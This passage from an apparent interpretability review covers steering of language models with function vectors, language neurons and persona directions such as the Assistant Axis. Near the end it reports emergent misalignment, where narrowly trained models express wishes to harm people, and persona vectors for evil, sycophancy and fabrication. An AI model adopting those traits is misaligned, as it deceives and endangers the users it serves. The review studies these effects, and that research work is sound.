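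The sample outputs from Llama-3-8B are more informative than the ratings. Asked for a positive review without any steering, the model wrote a list of study questions, beginning with "What is the purpose of this review?" It wrote a plain, favourable review when steered with the learning heads' vector, and repeated the instruction when steered with the recognition heads' vector. When steered with a vector from random heads, it thanked someone for their positive review, as a filmmaker might. The study questions and the thank-you note are both coherent text from identifiable frames, but a rating out of 10 shows only that they are bad reviews. These are single samples, but the thank-you note shows why experimenters should also read the output of their random controls.

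Later work found limits to these vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested them on negation in two small models, using only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten examples. When the task was to pick out the negating word in a sentence, the vectors recovered 80 to 90 percent of those answers, about as many as for antonyms. When the task was to mark the part of the sentence that the negation applies to, they recovered between 0 and 50 percent, and task vectors did better than function vectors. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that this is because task vectors overwrite the model's internal state, which can erase what earlier layers have computed, while adding a function vector cannot.

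A function vector also carries information about the prompt's format, not only the task. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for the same task from English word pairs, French word pairs and multiple-choice questions. The vectors from word pairs were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions. They then looked for attention heads whose outputs are similar whenever the relation between the words is the same, whatever the format, and summed those outputs into what they called concept vectors. Almost none of these heads were among those used to build the function vectors.

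Opiełka and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector using prompts with three antonym pairs, followed by two English–French translations and a new word. When the new word was "salty", Llama-3.1-70B assigned a probability of 49 percent to the start of the French translation and 2 percent to the antonym "sweet". The table lists the tokens whose probability rose most when the researchers added a vector for antonyms.

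| Prompts the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su" and "dou", up 31 and 27 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector from English pairs moved the model from translating to giving antonyms. The vector from French pairs did too, but the antonyms were in French ("su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", both words for "sweet"). The vector from multiple-choice questions mainly introduced the multiple-choice format. A vector extracted for a task may therefore also change the language or format. Concept vectors avoid most of these side effects, but across all the tests their effects were smaller when the formats matched, and they did very little in prompts without examples.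 They can change which of the tasks suggested by the prompt the model performs, but can barely introduce a new one.

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) finds that some of the heads behind a function vector work against the correct answer. The vector as a whole can therefore evoke a task even though some of its parts oppose individual answers.

### Prompts that mix several tasks

The "salty" prompt is an example of a prompt that fits more than one task. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, studied such prompts in three large models by mixing 20 examples of each of three or four tasks in random order. In one set, the examples were sums with answers in numerals, English, French or Spanish, and the prompt ended with "91 + 83 →". The models spread their probability over several correct answers at once. Xiong and colleagues summarise the behaviour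 with a formula that they describe as a simplification:

P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The sum is over the possible tasks. P(task | prompt) is the weight the model gives a task, and P(output | task, prompt) is the probability of the output if the model were doing only that task.

The models weighted the tasks unevenly although each task had the same number of examples. Llama-3 70B was biased towards numerals, Qwen-1.5 72B was biased towards English words, and GPT-3.5 had no strong bias. When the examples mixed naming a country's capital, naming its continent and writing its name in upper case, GPT-3.5 strongly favoured naming the capital. The order of the examples also matters, since the models that Opiełka and colleagues tested tended to continue with the more recent task even though it had fewer examples.

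Xiong and colleagues also trained a small model from scratch on tasks such as returning the second or sixth character of a string, with only one task in each prompt. When they later mixed examples of two tasks in a prompt, the probabilities the model gave to each task's answer followed the proportions of the examples, splitting roughly evenly for an even mixture. A model can therefore mix tasks without having trained on mixed prompts.

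Evidence from inside the models is consistent with this account. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), which also studies small models trained from scratch, finds that their task vectors represent a probability for each possible task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that a function vector is close to a weighted sum of vectors from the individual examples, with more weight on the examples that make the task clear.

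In Xiong and colleagues' formula, a frame shift changes P(task | prompt), while degradation worsens P(output | task, prompt). When a prompt mixes tasks, experimenters need to record the probability of each task's answer before they intervene. If they sample only one answer per prompt, they can mistake a model's existing split between two tasks for an effect of the intervention.

### The disagreement over induction heads

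An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came next. If a text contains "wax" followed by "wing", the head makes "wing" more likely after the next "wax". Many researchers have considered these heads the main mechanism of in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads does hardly more harm than removing random heads, as long as the function-vector heads stay in place. In experiments that differ from these in several ways, Yang and colleagues found that removing induction heads has much the same effect as removing recognition heads, with the model mostly answering outside the label set.

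| | Yin and Steinhardt | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a head an induction head | weight on the token to copy, in random sequences that repeat | weight on the label tokens in the task's own examples |
| Heads left in place | the top 2% of function-vector heads | none |
| Replacement for a removed output | its average | not stated |
| Tasks | 19 varied language tasks | 7 classification tasks with fixed labels |
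| Measure | accuracy | accuracy and task recognition ratio |

The choice of heads to leave in place explains much of the disagreement. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads without sparing any, accuracy also fell more than when they removed random heads. In the larger models, the extra loss disappeared once they spared the function-vector heads, so they attribute it to heads that are both types. To test whether such heads matter because of induction instead, they removed function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads, and accuracy still fell sharply.

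The overlap also depends on how induction heads are defined. Yang and colleagues select heads that put weight on the labels in the examples. Their recognition heads also do this, so the strong overlap between the two groups is not surprising. Yin and Steinhardt found no overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads in seven of their 12 models and 5 to 15 percent in the rest, although Yang and colleagues cite them as having found a strong overlap. However, induction and function-vector scores are correlated, and many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training and change later.

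The tasks probably contribute too. Labels appear repeatedly in a classification prompt, so a model can stay within the label set by copying any of them. Copying is much less useful for giving the antonym of a new word. Other experiments show that induction heads matter when a task depends on repeated tokens. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), setting induction heads to zero reduced two small models to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while removing random heads had little effect.

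The two findings are therefore compatible. Induction heads in the broad sense help a model reuse labels from its prompt, but those that aren't also function-vector heads add little on most other tasks. A direct test would score one model's heads in both ways, remove each group twice, once sparing the function-vector heads and once not, and classify the answers that fall outside the label set.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. In Llama-2-7B, replacing the outputs of token induction heads with averages stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation, synonyms and antonyms intact. Removing concept induction heads damaged those three tasks but spared exact copying.

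Removing 32 token induction heads made the model paraphrase sentences it would otherwise have copied word for word. A sentence beginning "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" became "I have reread my comments on his lines", and the rest of the sentence was reordered but kept its meaning. Llama-3-8B, asked to copy a short Python loop, rewrote it in a more compact form. This looks like a shift from copying to paraphrasing, though the evidence consists of examples. Feucht and colleagues chose 32 because it produced the effect without stopping the copying altogether.

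## Switching to another language

Language is the easiest of the four kinds of frame to check. Software can identify the language of a text from a sentence or two, so an experimenter can label thousands of outputs without human judges. But a frame shift involves more than the language of the output. A language detector may classify Spanish words in a meaningless order as Spanish, and it doesn't test whether a fluent Spanish answer is relevant to the question.

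### A neuron for German

Early evidence came from Pythia 70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) looked for single neurons whose activation separates German text from English. The best one, neuron 669 in layer 3, separated the two almost perfectly. Fixing its activation at its average on English text raised the model's loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

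That replacement value removes the signal that the text is German and also signals English, because it is the value the later layers usually receive on English text. Quirke and colleagues also found that the neuron directly raises the logits of common German tokens and has almost no direct effect on those of common English ones. It also enables later neurons that complete frequent German token sequences. The researchers picked 189 three-token sequences that depended on the neuron, and ablating it more than doubled the loss on them.

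Quirke and colleagues recorded loss but not the language of the predictions, so the model may have moved towards English or may only have become worse at German. Their results also show that a neuron can distinguish two languages without the model depending on it. At some point in training, the activations of 229 neurons distinguished German from English well, but ablating most of these neurons made no noticeable difference. Neuron 669 separated the two languages early in training, when ablating it raised the loss by only 0.4 percent, and the model came to depend on it later.

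### Removing a language

In the Italian email example, Tezuka and Inoue ablated one of two types of what they call transfer neurons. In the models they studied, each language occupies its own region of the residual stream in the early layers. The regions move together in the middle layers, close to the region for English, and separate again towards the end. Type-1 neurons, in the first 20 of 32 layers, push activity towards the shared region. Type-2 neurons, in the last 12, push it towards the region of the output language. If *x* is the residual stream just before the feed-forward step, α**v** is one neuron's contribution and *c* is the centre of the target region, the neuron's score is:

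score = average of [similarity(*x* + α**v**, *c*) − similarity(*x*, *c*)]

Tezuka and Inoue set the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of one type to zero and read 50 texts per language in Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian. Removing the type-1 neurons made LLaMA3-8B produce gibberish in every language, which is loss of frame. Its scores on exam questions in Japanese, Korean and French fell from between 20 and 27 percent to exactly zero. Random guessing would get some questions right, so the outputs probably contained no usable answers.

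With its type-2 neurons removed, LLaMA3-8B also wrote gibberish for many prompts, but it sometimes wrote coherent text in another language. Asked in Japanese for an email apologising for a missed deadline, it wrote one in English, addressed to a Mr. Smith. Mistral-7B produced the switch from Italian to English. Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese and a Korean question about overpopulation in a mixture of Korean and Japanese.

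Tezuka and Inoue give no count of these switches, saying only that they occur in "some cases", "occasionally" or in "a subset" of samples. They judged the texts themselves, using machine translation for Dutch, Korean and Italian, and did not compare them with texts written after removing random neurons. The examples show that a coherent switch can happen, but not how often it does or whether removing other neurons would also cause it.

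Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, tested what happens when several languages are suppressed in turn. To find language-specific neurons, they measured how often each neuron was active on text in each of 21 languages. Dividing these rates by their sum gives shares *p*, and the entropy of the shares measures how specialised the neuron is:

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

A neuron active in only one language has an entropy of 0, and one equally active in all 21 has about 3.04. Gurgurov and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those rarely active in any language. A neuron can count for more than one language. At their strictest threshold, Llama-3.1-8B had 1,492 neurons for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi, 269 for French and only 61 for English.

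They then asked the model 70 questions in English while suppressing the neurons for more and more languages.

| Languages suppressed | Languages in which answers appeared |
|---|---|
| English | Spanish, French and Russian, in a few cases |
| English and French | mainly Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic |
| Also Spanish, Italian and Portuguese | Russian, Arabic and Chinese |
| Also German, Russian and Arabic | Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese |

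Some answers stayed in English, Spanish or French despite the suppression. Gurgurov and colleagues call the languages the model switched to "fallbacks", and these are candidates for fallback frames. But with only English suppressed, switches were rare and occurred only when the neurons were set to −1. Setting them to 0 did not have the desired effect. In Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, they had to be set to −2.5. These negative values reverse a neuron's usual contribution rather than just removing it, and they may lie outside the range that ordinary text can produce. The experiment also lacks a comparison with random neurons set to the same values, and Gurgurov and colleagues did not score the quality of the answers. The results are therefore suggestive evidence of fallback frames but do not meet the full standard for a frame shift.

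### Supplying a language

Switches are much more common when the experimenter also supplies a target language. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six everyday questions, such as "How are you today?", in each of the 21 languages. To make the model answer in another language, they added to each of that language's neurons its average activation on text in that language. In some runs they also set the neurons for the question's language to zero, which helped in this experiment. A detector then checked the language of each answer. The table gives the share of answers in the intended language when they used the most specialised 1 or 5 percent of neurons.

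| Change to the target language's neurons | Question's language left alone, 1% / 5% | Question's language set to zero, 1% / 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Add their average activation | 31% / 43% | 42% / 55% |
| Replace their activation with the average | 23% / 33% | 36% / 43% |
| Add the difference from the average over other languages | 28% / 37% | 41% / 51% |

Even the best method failed almost half the time, and it worked better for languages that probably make up more of the training data. Adding to the neurons' activations worked better than replacing them, perhaps because adding preserves more of the information already there.

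In some of the sample answers, steering may have changed more than the language. When asked in Russian where it was from and steered towards German, the model said it was from Germany. When asked its name in French and steered towards Korean, it said it was Kim Min-su. Gurgurov and colleagues don't show the unmodified answers, so the speaker may not have changed. But as in the Italian email, the answers suit a speaker of the new language.

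Steering with whole directions has had higher success rates. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, gave three models a text in one language and steered them to continue it in another. They computed the steering vector from the difference in average activity between the two languages and added it only at tokens where features for the original language were active, which left other text mostly undisturbed. The continuation was in the intended language 72 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model and language. A continuation in the intended language counted as a success even if it was unrelated to the original text.

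*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) uses a stricter score. The model is asked to translate an English sentence without being told the target language, and is then steered towards a particular language. The score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. It is therefore very low both for fluent Spanish that doesn't translate the sentence and for output that stays in English.

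### When perplexity on Hindi improved

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) give the clearest warning about measurement in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They selected neurons specific to Hindi written in Devanagari, its usual script, but not to Hindi written in Latin letters. While a model processed Hindi, they replaced the activations of these neurons with averages from English text. They also did the reverse, putting Hindi averages into the corresponding English neurons. The table shows perplexity after each change divided by perplexity before it, averaged over 100 sentences.

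| Model | Hindi text, English averages | English text, Hindi averages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.31 | 1.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.74 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.68 | 5.21 |

The intervention cut Llama-3.2-1B's perplexity for Hindi by more than two thirds, while replacing the same number of random neurons cut it by only 3 percent. When Verma and colleagues read the continuations, they found that many had switched from Hindi to fluent English. Lower perplexity normally means better prediction, but here it fell because the model had switched to English, which is more predictable for it. They report the same problem in Gemma-2-2B.

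In Llama-3-8B the ratio instead rose sharply, which Verma and colleagues attribute to switches into other languages, such as Bengali. If they are right, a change of language improved the score in one model and made it much worse in another, depending on which language the model switched to. Perplexity can therefore fall or rise when a frame shift occurs.

This explanation works only if perplexity was measured on text that the model wrote itself. On a fixed Hindi sentence, a model that has switched to English should give the words less probability, which would raise perplexity. Verma and colleagues describe the measure as perplexity on sentences from a standard multilingual set, which suggests fixed text, but they explain the result by how likely the generated English is. The reported changes also imply that the unmodified Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of over 2,000 on English sentences, while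 a working model of that size would normally be in the tens. The continuations are therefore better evidence of a switch than the ratios, although Verma and colleagues say only that "many" switched and give no count. Running a language detector on the continuations would have supplied the count and exposed the problem.

### Script or language

A neuron that responds to Hindi may be responding to the language or only to its script, Devanagari. To distinguish these cases, Verma and colleagues converted texts in ten languages into Latin letters, searched for language-specific neurons again and compared the new set with the original. They measured overlap by dividing the number of neurons found in both sets by the number found in either, so 1 means the sets are identical and 0 means they share no neurons.

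Although the sentences and words were the same, the average overlap between the sets of neurons was only about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B, which suggests that the sets did not depend on the language alone. Overlap with the neurons for English was near zero, so Latin letters alone did not make the models process Hindi as English. Shuffling the word order, which leaves the script intact, changed the sets much less, with an overlap of about 0.60 in Llama-3-8B.

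Poor understanding of the converted text may explain some of the low overlap for Japanese and perhaps Hindi, but it can't explain much of it for Russian. Verma and colleagues tested the models' understanding by having them translate the converted text into English and scoring how close the results were in meaning to human translations. For Russian, Llama-3-8B scored 0.67 from Latin letters and 0.75 from Cyrillic, so it understood both. Its scores from Latin letters were much lower than from the original script for Hindi (0.42 and 0.72) and Japanese (0.14 and 0.67).

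The method may also exaggerate the role of script. Whether a neuron counts as specific to Hindi depends on how active it is on the other languages in the set, and Verma and colleagues converted the text in those languages too. Hindi and Urdu share much of their everyday vocabulary but use different scripts, so converting both removes one of the main differences between them. A neuron could drop off the list for Hindi because it now responds to Urdu, even if its response to Hindi stayed the same.

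Other results suggest that more than script matters. The minority of neurons that appeared in both sets were the best predictors of a language's family, grammar and sounds. Deng, Wan and colleagues also found that when a Korean noun followed the beginning of a Spanish sentence, a feature for Spanish became more active on the noun and the feature for Korean became less active, even though Korean has its own script. The effects were stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. These tests used only five sentences per language, but they show that language features depend on the surrounding text as well as on the letters of the current word.

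Verma and colleagues conclude that language-specific units mainly encode the written form. The evidence supports this for most of the neurons their method selects, though probably not for everything in a model that distinguishes languages. In the switches described above, a model that seems to fall back on a related language may therefore be falling back on a familiar script. Japanese and Chinese share many characters, and so do Korean and Japanese when Korean is written with Chinese characters, as it was in parts of Aya's mixed answer.

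### A setting or a default

An intervention could switch a model's output from one language to another, such as from Hindi to English, in two ways. It may change an internal setting for the output language, in which case the intervention itself selects English. Or several languages may be candidates at every token, and the intervention may weaken Hindi enough that the model defaults to English, which was already the next strongest.

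An invented example shows how a default could produce the pattern Gurgurov and colleagues found. Suppose a model is answering an English question, and the logits for Spanish and Russian are 2 and 1. The logit for English is 6, with 4 coming from the rest of the model and 2 from the English neurons, whose usual activation is 0.4.

| Activation of the English neurons | Logit for English | English | Spanish | Russian |
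|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, as usual | 6 | 98% | 2% | 1% |
| 0 | 4 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| −1 | −1 | 4% | 71% | 26% |

Setting the neurons to zero removes their support for English, but the rest of the model still favours it. At −1, they suppress English enough that the model switches to Spanish, even though the intervention does not promote Spanish. Suppressing Spanish as well would then favour Russian. The actual order of fallback languages was roughly this, and it varied somewhat between models, as one would expect if it reflected what each had learned in training.

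English also responds unusually to ablation, which supports the idea that it is the model's default language. Wong and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for features that were active on every sample of a language but not on random sequences of tokens. They typically found fewer than five per language at a given layer. Projecting out the two strongest features for Portuguese or German raised the model's loss on that language and had little effect on others. Doing the same for English had almost no effect at most layers. They suggest that information about English is entangled with general concepts and spread over many features. This would fit a model that uses English unless something pushes it towards another language. However, the method may also have missed the features that matter for English, since even the strongest one it found was barely active.

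Models sometimes fall back on languages other than English. In the published example, Aya Expanse switched from Japanese to Chinese, and some of the fallbacks from English were in Russian. Tezuka and Inoue explain switches to related languages by the layout of the residual stream. In their account, removing the type-2 neurons makes activity stop short of the intended language's region, in an area where the regions for related languages lie close together. In LLaMA3-8B, Dutch and Italian share roughly 675 of their top 1,000 type-2 neurons, and Japanese and Korean share roughly 540. Removing one language's neurons therefore also weakens related languages, so a related language can take over only if what remains is enough to support it.

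Some of the broken outputs are hard to reconcile with a single language setting for a whole text. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that remained specific to Hindi after word shuffling, the models sometimes changed script within a word. In one continuation by Llama-3.2-1B, the name "Lockwood" began with a Devanagari letter and continued in Latin letters, and the Hindi word for "tenants" had Latin letters in the middle. Removing random neurons did not cause this. Since a model writes one token at a time, competition between languages at each token could easily produce such mixtures.

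Other continuations from the same experiment switched entirely to English. After a Hindi sentence about a footballer named Vidal who had played 49 games for his club, the ablated model wrote that "the 49-year-old Spaniard" had been a regular in the first team. The English is fluent and on the right subject, but the model turned the number of games into the player's age. A language detector would record a clean switch and miss this damage to the content.

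Neither explanation requires a single neuron that controls the output language, and these experiments give no evidence of one. Pinning the German neuron raised the loss on German by about a tenth, and the later interventions changed dozens to thousands of neurons at once. Verma and colleagues likewise found no single, localised module for language. Simpler choices also seem to involve many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 neurons, counted separately at each position in the text, account almost completely for whether Llama 3.1 8B chooses a singular or a plural verb.

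The small number of language features that Wong and colleagues found doesn't contradict this, because a feature is a direction to which many neurons can contribute. Such a direction could be a language setting that an experimenter can change, which would explain why steering towards a chosen language works so often. But if languages compete, adding a direction for Spanish would also strengthen Spanish against the others, so successful steering fits both accounts. The fallbacks, the mixed words and the weak effect of removing English features fit competition better, with English usually the strongest competitor in models trained mostly on English.

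## Changing who is speaking

The steering towards Korean that led the model to output Kim Min-su as its name may have changed the speaker as well as the language. From here on, *persona* means the speaker whose words the model is producing. Speakers have names, histories and occupations, so experimenters can test for a change of persona by asking the model for these details.

Tone and traits are separate from who is speaking. An assistant that starts answering in rhyme has changed its tone, and one that starts flattering its users has acquired a trait, but either would still name the company that trained it if asked where it came from. Many researchers use "persona" more loosely. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, define it as a consistent pattern of behaviour, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic", which is closer to a trait.

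*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) extracts a direction for the user's role in a chat, as opposed to the assistant's. The direction points modestly away from most traits typical of assistants, such as being cooperative and accommodating.

### The Assistant and the average role

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text from many sources, and so to predict what many different people and characters would write. Post-training then turns this base model into a chat model by teaching it to answer as one speaker, a helpful AI that researchers call the Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal difference between the Assistant and other speakers in three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

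They began with 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. For each role, they wrote five system prompts (instructions placed before the conversation) telling the model to play it, and asked 240 questions under each prompt. A language model then judged whether each of the 1,200 answers was fully, partly or not at all in role. In a partly in-role answer, the model still identified as an AI but showed some of the role's attributes. To get a role's vector, they averaged the middle-layer residual stream over either its fully or its partly in-role answers. Some roles yielded two vectors, one for each kind of answer, and each model had between 377 and 463 vectors in total.

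Lu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the vectors, which finds the direction along which they vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first direction had bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it were similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The default Assistant, measured on answers given without a role to play, was 3 percent of the range from one end. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27 percent from either end. The roles therefore differ inside the models mainly in how much they resemble the Assistant.

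For steering, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction that points roughly the same way:

Assistant Axis = average activity as the default Assistant − average of the vectors for fully played roles

Moving away from the Assistant along this axis shifts the model towards the average of all the roles, not towards any one of them. Because the axis is a difference between two averages, it also includes any other differences between the two sets of answers, such as style. The judge counted an answer as fully in role only if it did not mention being an AI, so the axis probably also includes activity associated with such mentions.

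### Steering away from the Assistant

The main test used 50 roles close to the Assistant's end of the axis, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer. Unsteered models usually accept these roles while still identifying as an AI. Lu and colleagues wrote four system prompts for each role and asked the model five questions under each prompt, for 1,000 combinations. The questions were who it was, what its name was, where it came from, whether it was a large language model and whether it was role-playing. They steered at a middle layer and at every token position, and used a language model to sort the answers.

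| Label | What the judge counted |
|---|---|
| Assistant | identifies as an AI or names its developer, even while playing the role |
| Human | gives a human name or mentions lived experience, such as years of training |
| Nonhuman | gives itself a name like "AccountBot", or stays in role without mentioning AI or clearly posing as human |
| Mystical | speaks in theatrical or esoteric metaphors |

The judge could also label an answer ambiguous, other or nonsensical. Steering away from the Assistant raised the share of answers from other speakers in all three models, but the new speakers differed between models.

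| Model | Unsteered | Steered away from the Assistant | Steered to the extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | consistently an AI | the most likely of the three to become human | human at first, then mystical |
| Gemma 2 27B | usually an AI playing the role | mostly nonhuman, rarely human | mystical |
| Llama 3.3 70B | often human at once, but admits to role-playing when asked | the most likely to leave the Assistant, evenly split between human and nonhuman | mystical |

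Asked about its origins while playing an economist, unsteered Qwen correctly named Alibaba's Tongyi Lab as its developer. After steering, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, steered Qwen called itself Alex Carter instead of Qwen and claimed over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it became "C-17", who prayed to the god of the code.

The São Paulo answer meets the first two conditions for a frame shift. It is false as an account of where an AI came from, and it is a fluent answer from an economist. We don't know whether it meets the third condition, because this test compared steered models with unsteered ones, not with models steered by the same amount in random directions.

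The system prompt had already asked for an economist, so steering did not introduce that role either. Steering weakened the Assistant, and the role in the prompt became the fallback frame, much as Russian or Spanish did when Gurgurov and colleagues suppressed English. But the model filled out the character itself, adding a birthplace that was not in the prompt.

The "nonhuman" label is weaker evidence of a change in speaker than the "human" label. To count as human, an answer usually had to add something, such as a name or a past. Under the judge's rules, an answer would count as nonhuman even if the model stayed in role and only stopped mentioning that it was an AI. Gemma's results are mostly nonhuman, so they could include many answers in which little else had changed.

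The mystical answers are hard to assign to any particular speaker. When asked in the role of a judge who it was, steered Gemma called itself "the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Anthropic, where several of the study's authors work, suggests in a summary that this style may lie at the extreme of "average role-playing". That is plausible, because averaging over hundreds of roles cancels out particular names and jobs and keeps what the roles share, which may be mainly theatricality. Steering this strong may also create internal activity that no ordinary text would produce.

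### Steering models that have no Assistant

The axis might be meaningless in a base model if post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues first ran answers written by the chat version of Gemma through the base version and repeated the analysis. The main direction was almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 means an identical direction. Both versions read the same text, so this shows that the base model distinguishes Assistant-like text from other text, but not that it would write as the Assistant.

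In a steering experiment, the researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they gave the models openings to continue, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength.

Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive or professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer with a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, and that post-training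 later adds associations such as being an AI.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result for vectors that produce character traits. Vectors extracted early in pre-training still steer the model after post-training, so post-training seems to adjust existing directions.

### Features for identity, tone and address

The Assistant Axis combines many differences, but some smaller directions have more specific effects. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for them in Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model. The model answered emotional messages as the Assistant or as one of four characters (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), or it wrote stories. The researchers steered with sparse-autoencoder features that distinguished these settings. They produced 72 outputs per feature and kept 529 that had consistent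 effects.

| Effect of strengthening a feature | What changes |
|---|---|
| The text becomes formal, childlike or gritty | tone |
| A character keeps asking whether it can help but keeps its identity | trait |
| A character describes itself as an AI or a language model | part of the speaker's identity |
| The Assistant replaces the character and comments on how it would play the part | speaker |

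One of the AI-identity features also affected who was being addressed. When the researchers suppressed it, the model responded as if the user were talking about somebody else.

Only four features brought in the Assistant as a new speaker. Three of them still did so after the model had already replied in character, so they don't just garble the instruction that assigns the role. The steering was at twice each feature's highest recorded activation, and the effects may be milder at ordinary levels.

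Danilov and colleagues found no feature that imposed only the Assistant's way of speaking, but that style returned when they suppressed certain features for vivid narration. The clearest of these was active in 4 percent of the Assistant's samples, in every story and in at least 97 percent of samples for three of the four characters. For the fourth, a teacher whose style was the closest to the Assistant's, the figure was 45 percent. Strengthening the feature added imagery and mannerisms. Suppressing it produced text that read like the Assistant trying to play a character. Suppression also moved the model's internal activity towards the Assistant, and the difference between strengthening and suppressing the feature was clearly larger than for random features.

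Ordinary conversation can cause some of the same shifts away from the Assistant without any intervention. The same feature was active in 23 percent of samples in which a user expressed stress to the default Assistant, and when it was active the Assistant sometimes became theatrical, even adding stage directions. In simulated conversations, Lu and colleagues found that all three of their models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when helping with code but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed the models about their own nature.

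### Traits that spread after narrow training

Most work on persona vectors concerns traits. In Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues extracted directions for "evil", sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Adding one of these directions to a model's activations produced the trait. Narrow training can produce the same traits by accident. In the same study, models trained on data such as wrong answers to maths problems became more evil and sycophantic in general, and steering against the vectors afterwards reversed the change.

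A second result from 2025 comes closer to a change of speaker. Models trained to write insecure code can later say in unrelated conversations that they want to harm people, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Wang and colleagues traced this in OpenAI's GPT-4o to features that became more active after such training. The most influential, the "toxic persona" feature, also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Steering with this feature strengthened or weakened the misaligned behaviour.

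The link to quoted characters suggests that the training made the model draw on a kind of speaker it already represented. But malicious answers don't show that the speaker changed, because the Assistant could acquire a bad trait and still identify as an AI. Scoring answers to "Who are you?" with Lu and colleagues' labels would help distinguish a change of speaker from a change in the Assistant's traits.

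How far the behaviour spreads also depends on which layers are trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained five models on unsafe medical advice and counted unsafe answers on other subjects, such as do-it-yourself repairs. The behaviour spread less when they trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three, even when the models gave unsafe medical advice at the same rate. If training simply replaced the speaker, the spread should have been similar in both cases.

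### One character among many

Marks and colleagues connect these results with their *persona selection model*, in which pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Lindsey co-wrote both this account and *The Assistant Axis*, so the account and some of its main evidence do not come from independent teams.

The account can take the same form as Xiong and colleagues' formula for mixed prompts, with characters in place of tasks. Post-training raises the Assistant's weight, P(character | prompt), and steering away from the Assistant lowers it, so another character takes over. In two simpler explanations, the character stays the same and steering changes only what it says, P(answer | character, prompt). Steering might just remove the habit of saying "I am an AI", or just add a literary style.

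The loss of a habit could explain many of the nonhuman answers, but it explains the São Paulo answer less well. A model that can no longer give the Assistant's answer still has to write something, and it might draw on the economist the prompt has just described. But the economist would then be supplying the answer, which amounts to a change of speaker. The base models are even harder to explain this way, because they had no trained habit of identifying as an AI, yet the same direction changed their speakers' jobs and purposes.

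A literary style explains the mystical prose well. Some of the milder answers are florid too, including the economist's, which describes a pulse that follows "the ebb and flow of markets". But steered Qwen also introduced itself as "Alex Carter, a seasoned software developer and debugger", which is not literary at all. Danilov and colleagues' results partly support both sides. Some features change tone without changing identity, but their main narration feature changes both the style and how fully the model inhabits a character, so a purely stylistic explanation is hard to rule out for that feature in Gemma 3 4B.

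Choices are better evidence than self-descriptions, because a disclaimer or a style should not affect what a speaker prefers. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and found a direction in its activity that predicts which tasks it prefers. They then took 500 harmful tasks, each paired with a benign one on the same topic, and compared their scores along this direction.

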